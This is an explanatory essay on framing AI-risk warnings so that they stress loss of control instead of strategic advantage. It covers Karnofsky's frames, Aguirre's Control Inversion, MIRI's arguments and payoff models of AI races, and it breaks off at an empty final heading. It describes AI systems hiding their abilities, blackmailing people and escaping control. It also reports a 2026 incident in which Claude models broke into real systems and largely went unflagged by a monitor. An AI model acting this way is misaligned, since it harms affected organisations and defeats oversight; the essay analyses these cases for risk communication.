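# Warning about AI without advertising a prize: messages that stress loss of control over strategic advantage

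## How a warning about AI can advertise a prize

Since the 2010s philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, heads of AI companies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could bring catastrophe, up to the extinction of humanity. To explain how a program could do so much harm, they have to describe how capable it might become. A minister, general or investor who hears that a coming technology will outmatch every human institution may decide that the sensible course is to own it before a rival does. Some people who worry about this argue for the uncontrollability message, whose main point is that no person, company or state would control a superintelligence, so none would gain by building it.

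### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word common with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and some writers shorten "artificial superintelligence" to ASI. The word gained a second meaning in the United States in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order uses the definition in an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, whereas people who warn of catastrophe use the word in Bostrom's much narrower sense.

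A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. The fear is that developers could train such a system by accident, and that it would pursue its own objectives and push humans aside, or kill them where they got in the way. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, treats this as a hypothesized risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes it as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining that control can be very costly. "Anyone" here includes whoever built the system. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists some of the abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

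The remaining term, "decisive strategic advantage", causes trouble because it doesn't specify who holds the advantage. Bostrom, who coined it, requires the holder to have advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, lists human beings, governments, computers and emulated brains (software copies of human ones) as possible contestants in his scheme. The phrase describes a catastrophe if the machine holds the advantage, but a victory if a government does. The glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also allows the holder to be any "agent" and keeps the standard of complete world domination.

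Writers who want to prevent an AI disaster also use the language of strategic advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, supposes that a nation racing to superintelligence hopes for an advantage big enough "to effectively take over the world". It then asks how intelligent a system would have to be for that, and whether cyber attacks or mass persuasion would be enough. These are fair questions for anyone studying a racing state's aims, but a defence planner could also read them as requirements for a system to build.

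Mateusz points out that people who favour racing mostly avoid Bostrom's term and describe what they hope to gain in their own words. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives two examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage" and complete dominance over those without it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats both as Bostrom's idea under another name. That may be slightly unfair to Amodei, whose proposal also offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition, but the reward is recognizably of the same kind.

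### Karnofsky's story

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, put the problem as a short story in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), a post on his blog. A speaker wants a friend to care about the risks of AI and plans to argue two things:

- (a) AI could become extremely powerful and important within their lifetimes.
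- (b) Building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous.

The speaker has little choice but to start with AI's power, because a friend who thinks of AI as a better autocomplete has no reason to mind how carelessly companies build it. He will not listen to the claim about danger until he accepts some version of the claim about power. Unfortunately, the claim about power is also easier to understand. By the end of the conversation, the friend believes that AI could be tremendously powerful but has not yet taken in why haste would be dangerous. He then says that people or countries he likes had better build it first, and sets out to help them do it as fast as possible.

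The friend's reasoning is sound, given what he has absorbed. If a technology will decide a great deal and somebody is going to build it, it matters who does. Only the half of the warning he missed, that building AI hastily is dangerous, could have stopped him, and that half is much harder for a listener to grasp. Accepting that AI will become powerful takes little more than extending a visible trend. To accept the danger, he would need some idea of how a system could come to have goals its makers never chose, and why they might not notice in time. Karnofsky thinks it is far harder to convey this "how and why" than to get people to nod along to the idea that AI could be dangerous.

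Simply calling AI "dangerous" doesn't help much either, because, as Karnofsky remarks, the word tends to imply "powerful and important". A vague warning can therefore affect the listener in the same way as a boast. Governments buy missiles, for example, because they are dangerous to the people they are aimed at. Karnofsky worried most about people in and around government, especially in national security, whose likely response he imagined as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first". The danger offsets the appeal of the power only when the listener understands that the builder would be in danger too.

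In early 2023, a speaker still had to persuade listeners that AI might become very powerful. In late 2026, many already believe it, and some have heard it from the top of government. Giella reports that the September order on "Super Intelligence" cites the technology's "limitless opportunities" for Americans. In early December, Trump said that the technology is indeed super, that it might sometimes be "too super", and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The name emphasizes the technology's power, and Trump mentioned the danger only in passing. A speaker facing such an audience may be able to skip the first step of Karnofsky's story, but has to start at the point where the friend is already leaving.

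### Caution and competition

Karnofsky uses two frames, or views about which question matters most, to describe what happened to the friend. He had set them out earlier in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). In the caution frame, the main danger is haste, which could leave everyone worse off, while in the competition frame, what matters most is who builds powerful AI first. The friend took up the competition frame because it was easier to grasp.

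The caution frame rests on Karnofsky's ranking of the ways the world might go through the arrival of AI that can automate science and technology. The worst is misaligned AI. The next, slightly better in most versions, is a scramble in which countries or coalitions that already have AI this capable try to outgrow one another or go to war, which might end with one person or regime permanently in charge. A better outcome is a world whose governments have negotiated limits in advance. The best is a world that coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what future they want. The two good outcomes are more likely when there is more time and trust, and a race reduces both.

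Only the bottom outcome in this ranking is a loss of control to machines. The danger in the scramble comes from humans who control their AI, at least for a while. The caution frame is therefore wider than the uncontrollability message, which includes only loss of control as a reason for going slowly.

The caution and competition frames lead people to different work. Someone in the caution frame might try to build trust between the great powers, perhaps with an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, the international meetings that aim to lower the risk of military conflict. He might also discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research. Someone in the competition frame looks for the country or laboratory most likely to use AI well and tries to speed it up. Karnofsky notes that actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other. A listener who hears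 a call to compete in a warning meant to urge caution may therefore spend his career on what the speaker wanted to prevent.

Karnofsky expected people to overrate the competition frame by default, more because of temperament and incentives than argument. In his view, people get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about helping everybody avoid a bad outcome caused by sloppy design or pressure to rush. They are also too sure of who the good guys are. Work that follows from the competition frame pays better and is more fun than asking others to slow down. People easily feel the fear of falling behind a frightening rival, whereas a poor outcome for the long-run future is abstract. Misaligned AI also sounds like science fiction, so listeners tend to picture *The Terminator* and stop following the details.

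The competition frame may still be right. Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames" and was unsure which was more useful. The answer depends largely on how hard it is to align an AI, that is, to build one that does not end up with goals of its own, and specialists disagreed widely about this. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers almost everywhere in between. If the low figures are right, the friend who went to build AI made a defensible choice. The frames can also overlap, since a person may fear misaligned AI above everything and still want one country to hurry, so that it gains enough of a lead to slow down later. Because so many such questions were open, Karnofsky ended the series with *Call to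 vigilance* (2021) instead of the usual call to action.

### Has it happened?

Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like the story play out in "multiple significant instances", but added that he should not give specific examples. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the listeners missed the claim about danger, heard it and disagreed, or would have joined the race without any warning. Karnofsky was well placed to see such things, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2016. *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), a podcast interview from that same January, covers the grant under a heading about whether he regretted it. His testimony is a good reason to take the story seriously, but it does not show how often warnings backfire. He rejected the stronger view that efforts to raise awareness had so far done more harm than good.

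In something close to the story, influential people have publicly reasoned from the power of AI to the need to get there first. According to Mateusz, the argument that America must be first to an AI that could settle the world's future became prominent only in 2024, spread mostly by two essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ from the friend in the story, since both knew the case about misaligned AI well before they wrote. Their essays suggest that a person can understand both the power of AI and the danger of misalignment and still choose to compete.

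A warning from November 2026 is evidence to the contrary. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, had said in 2023 that the United States must "move fastest on the technology". After Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that building an atomic bomb was a homework problem by comparison. This made AI's power sound very tempting, but in the same post he wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of an AI that improved itself without restraint. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Commentators on the left and the right reacted with alarm. One member of Congress, quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*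 (Giella, 2026), wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. None of the replies in the two articles called for building superintelligence first.

This is some evidence, since the post made both claims and the people quoted responded to the danger. But they were mostly media figures and politicians speaking in public, and journalists chose whom to quote. The officials who worried Karnofsky most would have little reason to announce on social media that they had drawn the opposite lesson. Meta still expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI.

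### The proposed remedy

The remedy is to keep warning about AI but change the message in two ways. The first is to stress that nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence. It would threaten the company or country that built it along with everyone else, so there would be nothing to win by finishing first. Karnofsky explains that this should help because people who think an AI could harm its own makers have less reason to hurry ahead of their rivals, and more reason to move slowly and work with them. The second is to avoid the vocabulary of advantage, which includes "dominance" and "military superiority" as well as Bostrom's term. The sentence "whoever builds it first will rule the world" also suggests a reward, even when the speaker means it as a warning. Someone following the advice would say instead that whoever builds it first will lose control of it, and that everyone else's survival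 will depend on the result.

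## Deciding how strong a claim to make about control

Few people would dispute that nobody would control a misaligned superintelligence. An AI that outmatches everyone and pursues its own goals is out of control almost by definition. For the same reason, the statement deters hardly anyone, since an ambitious listener can accept it and reply that he is going to build an aligned one. To put him off, a speaker has to predict how that attempt would go, and could make any of four predictions:

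- Nobody could ever control a superintelligence, however carefully they made it.
- Nobody could control a superintelligence that they had made with present methods.
- Whoever makes a superintelligence runs a substantial chance of losing control of it.
- Whoever makes a superintelligence would control it only briefly.

People who warn about AI often slide from one of these claims to another, sometimes within a paragraph. The claims are worth keeping apart because each needs different evidence and gives someone tempted to build AI first a different reason to stop.

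### What each claim means for a builder

Control would be permanently impossible only if the gap in intelligence itself ruled it out, regardless of later discoveries. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is the best-known defender of this view. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on several fields and past AI failures, and concludes that there is "a strong case for impossibility of complete control". He argues, among other things, that systems become more autonomous as they become more capable, which reduces human control. The Great Simplification's notes for *Don't Build Gods*, a podcast episode with Yampolskiy, leave out the word "complete" and describe safe general superintelligence as a mathematical impossibility.

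Whether complete control is possible depends on what the term means. Sawsan Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* also argues that it is out of reach, and defines it as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. No general has that over an army, yet we don't usually call armies uncontrolled. Part of the argument for impossibility comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine whether every possible program will ever stop, and a later theorem extends this to almost any question about what a program does. So no single test could sort all safe AIs from all dangerous ones. But a builder needs assurance about only one program, and may be able to write it so that people can check it.

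The claim that control is impossible deters more strongly than the others, because anyone who believes it has no hope of ever commanding a superintelligence, however skilled or well-intentioned they are. It is also the easiest to refute, since one credible design for a controllable system would be enough, and a listener who doubts the proof may reject the rest of the warning too.

The claim about present methods is narrower. Developers now train very large neural networks until the networks behave the way the developers want. The claim is that this process cannot reliably give a system the goals or limits its makers chose, and it could stay true even if somebody later found a better process. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, holds this view. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares called their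 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes them as warning about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". The title leaves out that condition, so a speaker who repeats only the title makes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

The claim that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence gives builders a reason to wait, but it can also sound like an invitation to find a method first. An official who hears it may well start thinking about a research budget. MIRI (2024) anticipated this response in a briefing on extinction risk, writing that even a well-funded crash programme would not be able to correctly identify the solutions that would keep us alive. A speaker who omits this point may unintentionally argue for an AI Manhattan Project.

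The claim that there is a substantial chance of losing control is much easier to support than the claim that control will fail, because a speaker only has to show that nobody can confidently rule failure out. Many people who reject MIRI's near-certainty accept this weaker claim. Speakers often quote a figure from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who once suggested 10% over the next 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments and on another occasion said more than 50%. But both figures are for AI wiping out humanity or threatening its existence. People could lose control of a system and survive, or die because of a system that somebody controlled, so neither figure can be used directly as the chance that a builder loses control. Even a builder who accepts a figure of 10% may think the gamble is worth taking if the prize is large or if he dreads what a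 rival would do.

Under the last claim, the builder has some control at the start. The claim is true if a system begins under human direction and escapes it as the system grows more capable, or as its owners hand it more decisions. Anthony Aguirre writes in *Control Inversion* (2025) that the first developer "would not control or possess it for long if at all". The claim is awkward to make to someone who wants to win, because it implies that he would get part of what he wants. If a month of control is enough to disable a rival's computers or missiles, he may settle for a month and hope to switch the system off afterwards. He might also use that month to have the system work out how to control its successor.

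To close that loophole, the speaker has to argue that a system weak enough to control is too weak to defeat a well-armed state, and that by the time it is strong enough, its owner has already lost control of it. This further claim about how abilities develop may be right, but it doesn't follow from saying that control would last "only briefly". A system might gain narrow military or hacking skills well before it gains the general cunning that would make it uncontrollable.

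### Aguirre's *Control Inversion*

Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. *Control Inversion* is among the most direct attempts to show that winning the race would be worthless. He starts by defining "meaningful human control" as five properties that a system must have:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what it is doing and why
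- goal modification, so that they can change what it is trying to achieve
- behavioural boundaries, so that they can set limits which it will keep
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular decision
- emergency shutdown, so that they can turn it off

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, explains why the word "meaningful" is needed, since humans who hold control in name but can't exercise it have lost it. Aguirre's list defines meaningful control concretely enough that an official could turn it into questions for a company. The list is also demanding, because an AI that shut down whenever anyone asked would still fail if nobody could follow its reasoning. Some governments would be content with an AI like that.

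Aguirre then gives three arguments that people could not keep this kind of control over a superintelligence. The first is that control creates conflict. Controlling an agent means stopping it from doing some of what it would otherwise do, so the controllers end up opposing something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He expects them to lose, whatever restraints they started with. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, he explains that the conflict would arise because a highly competent agent will tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its final goal, since both help with nearly any goal. The argument therefore assumes that the AI's goals and its controllers' wishes differ in some respect.

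His next argument doesn't rely on that assumption. He holds that even if developers could align a superintelligence perfectly, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless. He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of everyone else in a growing company. More than sixteen days pass at the company while the executive sleeps for a night, and almost a year passes during a week away. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who discusses the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 435*, describes what happens next. The staff mean well but can't wait, so they route decisions around the boss until the company more or less runs itself, and the executive loses control without anyone rebelling.

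Aguirre used a starker comparison in the earlier chapter. A person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors, and company bylaws telling everyone to do what the fern wants wouldn't help. He also cited Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of control theory. In his rough statement of it, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. Read literally, that would rule out a lot of control that plainly exists. A driver has a steering wheel and some pedals, far fewer controls than a car has moving parts. These are enough because the driver cares about only a few things, such as speed and direction, and engineers have designed the rest of the car to serve them. A superintelligence with its own aims could upset the things people care about in more ways than they could counter. It is less clear that the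 law rules out control of a superintelligence that reliably kept to a few simple limits.

Aguirre's remaining argument is about the pressures on the people who build AI. Companies and states are racing, so they skimp on controls. Customers and commanders whose competitors let AI make decisions will have to do the same or fall behind, until the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Systems may also copy themselves and spread. These are strong reasons to expect control to fail in practice, but they depend on choices that people could make differently. The same is true of his claim that AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence faster than most people assume, because it could improve itself in several ways. In the earlier chapter, he allows that people could still limit this runaway improvement, especially if only a few parties held the technology and felt no pressure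 to race.

Aguirre concludes from all this that advanced AI would absorb power instead of granting it. A tool adds to what its owner can do, but an AI that is intelligent, general and autonomous also takes over the decisions, so its owners have less say with every task they hand over, even as the results improve. The race is then self-defeating, because it determines only who brings an uncontrollable power into the world. In the earlier chapter he wrote that if humanity loses control to AI, the United States government and the Chinese Communist Party lose control of their countries too.

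But Aguirre also concedes that a technical path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems, whose properties people can prove mathematically. Developers would have to build these systems with extreme care and expand their abilities gradually, which would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. In a footnote to the earlier chapter, he explains that he says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact" because the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and because he holds out hope for a general intelligence built by totally different methods.

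Aguirre calls control "essentially unattainable", but he doesn't quite claim that it is impossible forever. In a single abstract he moves between near-impossibility, a forecast about the current path and a prediction of brief control. His evidence best supports the forecast about the current path, which is enough for his conclusion about today's race. A speaker who borrows from *Control Inversion* should probably use that claim. The paper has reached people inside the race. Clark found its slow-executive analogy "quite persuasive" and thought such arguments were getting harder to rebut, but Anthropic has kept building more capable models.

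### Why MIRI expects every builder to lose control

MIRI reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which depends on misalignment throughout. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to its views, starts from the observation that developers grow modern AIs more than they design them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. The developers chose the process, but they can't tell from the numbers what the system is trying to do.

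Companies also want AI that can finish long, complicated projects, which requires a system to foresee obstacles and keep finding ways around them. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that always plays to win and adjusts whenever an opponent's move gets in the way, all without having any feelings about winning. An AI that pursued goals in the world the same way would treat people as obstacles if they tried to change its goals or switch it off, because either would make its current goals less likely to be achieved.

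This would be welcome if the goals were good, but MIRI thinks they almost certainly wouldn't be. Training rewards behaviour, and many different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but produced creatures that like sugar. Liking sugar served that purpose well enough until humans could make junk food. In the same way, a trained AI would probably pursue something that matched its developers' wishes in training but diverges from them once the system has more options. MIRI thinks the common comparison to a genie that grants a wish too literally is optimistic, because developers don't yet have a way to make the wish.

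The builder may be unable to catch the mistake and correct it, as engineers normally do, because some of the worst problems appear only when a system is capable enough to defeat attempts at correction. Developers therefore have to get it right on what MIRI calls the first critical try. A system that understood its position would also have a reason to behave well until it was that capable. MIRI warns in its briefing that such an adversary would hide its full abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. A builder who seemed to have brief control, say for a year, would have no way of knowing whether he had been in charge or the AI had been waiting. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose the contest that follows because AIs can copy themselves almost at once, think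 faster, work without rest, and pay, persuade or blackmail people to act for them.

MIRI's argument suits the uncontrollability message because it applies to any builder, whether American or Chinese, greedy or public-spirited. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. Yet even MIRI doesn't claim that control is impossible. It expects that AI could in principle be built without these defects, and treats this as a long-term hope.

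### Replies from people who expect control to hold

MIRI relies on the comparison with evolution, but optimists have a good answer to it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison, in which chimpanzees would have been wise to be careful about building humans. But Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, adds that humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build new agents and give them power. Chimpanzees did not design us and evolution had no foresight, whereas developers choose the training data and what to reward. They can also run thousands of copies through different tests, look inside the network to some extent, and withhold access to money or weapons until they are satisfied.

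MIRI answers that all of this works on behaviour that developers can see, in situations where the AI can't yet defeat them. An optimist can reply that AI gains power gradually, so developers can learn from each generation about the next. The disagreement is then about whether lessons from systems that could not defeat their makers apply to systems that could. If they mostly do, the claim about present methods looks too strong, since developers can improve those methods along the way. If they don't, a long record of well-behaved models is weak evidence that more powerful ones will behave well. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building a system that could defeat its makers.

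Another reply, which applies particularly to Aguirre's argument from speed, is that the builder may not need control in Aguirre's sense. Suppose that a superintelligence cared about what its makers cared about, but no human could follow or overrule it. By Aguirre's definition the makers would have lost control, yet they might get nearly everything they raced for. A minister who wants his country safe and rich could accept a loyal system that he doesn't understand. The best response is that nobody could check or repair the system's loyalty, so it would have to be right from the start and stay right. That response is powerful, but it brings back the question of whether alignment would succeed, which the argument from speed was meant to avoid.

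Some AI companies hope to get around the difficulty by having each generation of AI help to align the next. Aguirre responds by using the fern analogy again. The fern wins over a first-grader with its pleasant fronds, the first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but in the end the company will serve the fern only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. The analogy depends on loyalty declining at each step, whereas supporters of the plan hope that each AI will be better than people at spotting disloyalty in the next. Theoretical work by MIRI suggests that the plan is unsound.

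In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), written against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the scenario *AI 2027*, El Louadi rejects the whole line of argument. El Louadi holds that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or misalignment that resists correction, and that progress has been smooth and increasingly expensive. On this view, models' flattery of users looks more like excessive deference than scheming, and talk of extinction distracts the public from surveillance and from the concentration of power in a few companies.

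Some of this was doubtful even at the time. El Louadi called current models "narrow", which hardly fits systems that were already drafting legal briefs and solving advanced mathematics problems, as AI Frontiers had noted two months earlier. Smooth progress is also less comforting than it sounds, because Aguirre's slow executive loses control of a company just as surely if it speeds up gradually as if it speeds up overnight. And MIRI could count flattery as evidence for its own side, since developers wanted helpful models and got models that seek approval. El Louadi makes a stronger point in noting that the argument depends on several steps nobody has seen happen. This is a strong objection to presenting the conclusion as certain, but a weak one to claiming a substantial chance, because many years without a superintelligence provide almost no evidence about how one would behave.

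### What the incidents of 2026 add

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In July, Anthropic had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. The September assessment concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that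 the systems were real, Mythos 5 largely continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had earlier noted, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Comprehensibility and behavioural boundaries fared worst of Aguirre's five properties. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. Its researchers could not find a single root cause, and they missed a break-in from January when they first searched the records. The plan of using AI to watch AI also looks less promising, because one of the company's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

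Anthropic's follow-up tests also give optimists some support. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Extra alignment training also reduced the biased reasoning. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had scored 21% and 22%, so the rate is still higher than it was before Mythos 5. The newest models also behaved better than the older ones in a separate test of whether models try to break out of a restricted environment. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought the situation was fake.

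These incidents show that a leading developer could not predict from its own tests what its models would do to real organizations, and Anthropic itself calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful future models an unsolved problem. A speaker can fairly use this to support the claim that there is a substantial chance of losing control, and as modest evidence about present methods. The incidents do not support the claim that control is impossible, because a correct network setting would have prevented all four break-ins. They also do not show how a superintelligence would behave, or reveal an AI with long-term aims of its own, which is what MIRI fears. The models kept to their tasks, did not try to hide what they were doing, and did not work with other copies. Nobody tried to switch one off and failed.

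### Choosing the claim

A speaker should claim no more than he believes, and should know which of the four claims his advice depends on. If he wants governments to hold off for now, he can rely on the claim about present methods, as long as he also explains why a hurried research programme wouldn't fix them. Adding that control is impossible forever would help him little, and he probably couldn't prove it. If he wants humanity never to build superintelligence, he needs to argue that control is impossible or give another reason, such as that even an obedient superintelligence would be too dangerous in anybody's hands.

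Overclaiming is also easy to detect. An official who is told that nobody could control a superintelligence can look up Hinton's 10% estimate, and may then discount everything else the speaker said. A speaker who privately puts the chance of losing control at one in five could say instead that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, and that there is a serious chance that whoever builds one first will lose control of it. He would then have more to explain, because a listener who hears that there is a one-in-five chance of disaster will want to know what he gets if the disaster doesn't happen.

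## Checking whether the claim removes the reason to race

A listener who asks what he gets if the disaster doesn't happen is weighing a gamble. He has to compare the likelihood and harm of losing control with the value of winning, and guess what his rivals will do. A warning can convince him that the danger is real and still leave racing as his best choice. A speaker can check for this beforehand, at least roughly, using simple models of the gamble that several researchers have built.

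### Arms races and suicide races

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, distinguished an arms race from a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line.

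*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, illustrates an arms race with small numbers. Each country can spend 1 to build nuclear weapons, and a country that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both stay at 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building whatever its rival does, though both would prefer that neither built.

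In a suicide race, whoever builds alone gains nothing. Tegmark thinks the race to general AI is one because we are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that machines smarter than people could take over, and merely predict that they themselves will not lose control. Someone who shares their prediction will still see an arms race, so calling it a suicide race won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept Tegmark's forecast.

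Tegmark borrows a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play". A reader replied under the essay that the winning move is agreement, which is different from not playing. Under Tegmark's own definition, both sides lose when either one finishes, so a country that stops alone can still lose everything to its rival's project.

Many listeners will resist the idea that there may be no reason to race, because companies and governments are plainly racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replies that what people are doing may differ from what is in their interest. Champions could play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain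 treasure or soldiers. A city that sees others doing this still has no good reason to join in.

### How likely loss of control has to be

The August 2026 post goes on to work out when racing stops being worthwhile. Two equal rivals each choose whether to build superintelligence. Whoever gets there first has some chance, q, of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both. If the winner keeps control, it gains an amount, Win, at the loser's expense. If neither builds, nothing changes. With Catastrophe as the size of the loss when control fails, one country's expected payoffs are:

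| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − q) × Win − q × Catastrophe |
| **Build** | (1 − q) × Win − q × Catastrophe | −q × Catastrophe |

When both sides build, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the gain and loss cancel out and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

Suppose first that the rival holds back. Building is then worse than doing nothing if q × Catastrophe is larger than (1 − q) × Win. Rearranging this gives the condition for restraint:

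q > Win ÷ (Win + Catastrophe)

The tipping point is a 50% chance of losing control if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the tipping point, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back.

If the rival builds, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether or not the country joins in. Building is then better by (1 − q) × Win, which is positive unless q is 100%, as in the pure form of Tegmark's suicide race. A country that expected to lose control 99 times out of 100 would still build if it were sure that its rival would. This result depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI matters. If the loser's AI could also escape, joining the race would add to the danger, and restraint could be better even against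 a rival that builds.

A warning that leaves q below 100% can still help, because it reduces how much a country needs to trust its rival. With the same payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than (1 − q) × Win ÷ (q × Catastrophe). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that puts q at 10% must be certain that its rival will hold back. At 20% it needs to be 44% confident, and at 50% only 11%. Persuading officials that control is unlikely therefore makes an agreement easier to reach, even when it isn't enough to make them stop unilaterally.

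The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had argued that making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival built one that worked. On this view, restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, that is right for someone who values winning more than he fears catastrophe, but a lower chance is enough to justify restraint for anyone who thinks catastrophe is much worse. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more.

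Not everyone accepts that Catastrophe is much larger than Win. One commenter pointed out that a winner might see a chance to shape the entire future of the universe, which could make Win as large as Catastrophe or larger. If Win were twice as large, the tipping point would be 67%. The commenter doubted that officials think this way, but added that a leader who expects to die of old age may see getting superintelligence soon as his only hope of a very long life. The model doesn't account for what such a leader would expect to lose by waiting.

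*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result for a race in which one of two countries is certain to succeed and each can choose only how much to rush. Rushing exposes both countries to a shared harm. If A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, and x is the chance that a careful country still beats one that rushes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the harm is smaller than (0.5 − x) × (A − B). When the harm is larger, it is a coordination game, in which mutual caution is stable. If x is 30%, rushing improves a country's chances by only 20 percentage points, so mutual caution is stable once the harm exceeds a fifth of the gap between the two payoffs. A speaker therefore doesn't need to show that the harm outweighs the whole advantage of coming first, only that it outweighs the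 part a country can expect to gain by rushing.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which both countries earn something from ordinary AI along the way. The less likely general AI is to arrive in any given round, the more those earnings matter. If careful development also earns more in the meantime, cooperation can hold even when the prize for rushing exceeds the shared cost. A speaker who stresses that superintelligence is imminent may undermine this reason to cooperate.

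### The two thresholds in the 2026 model

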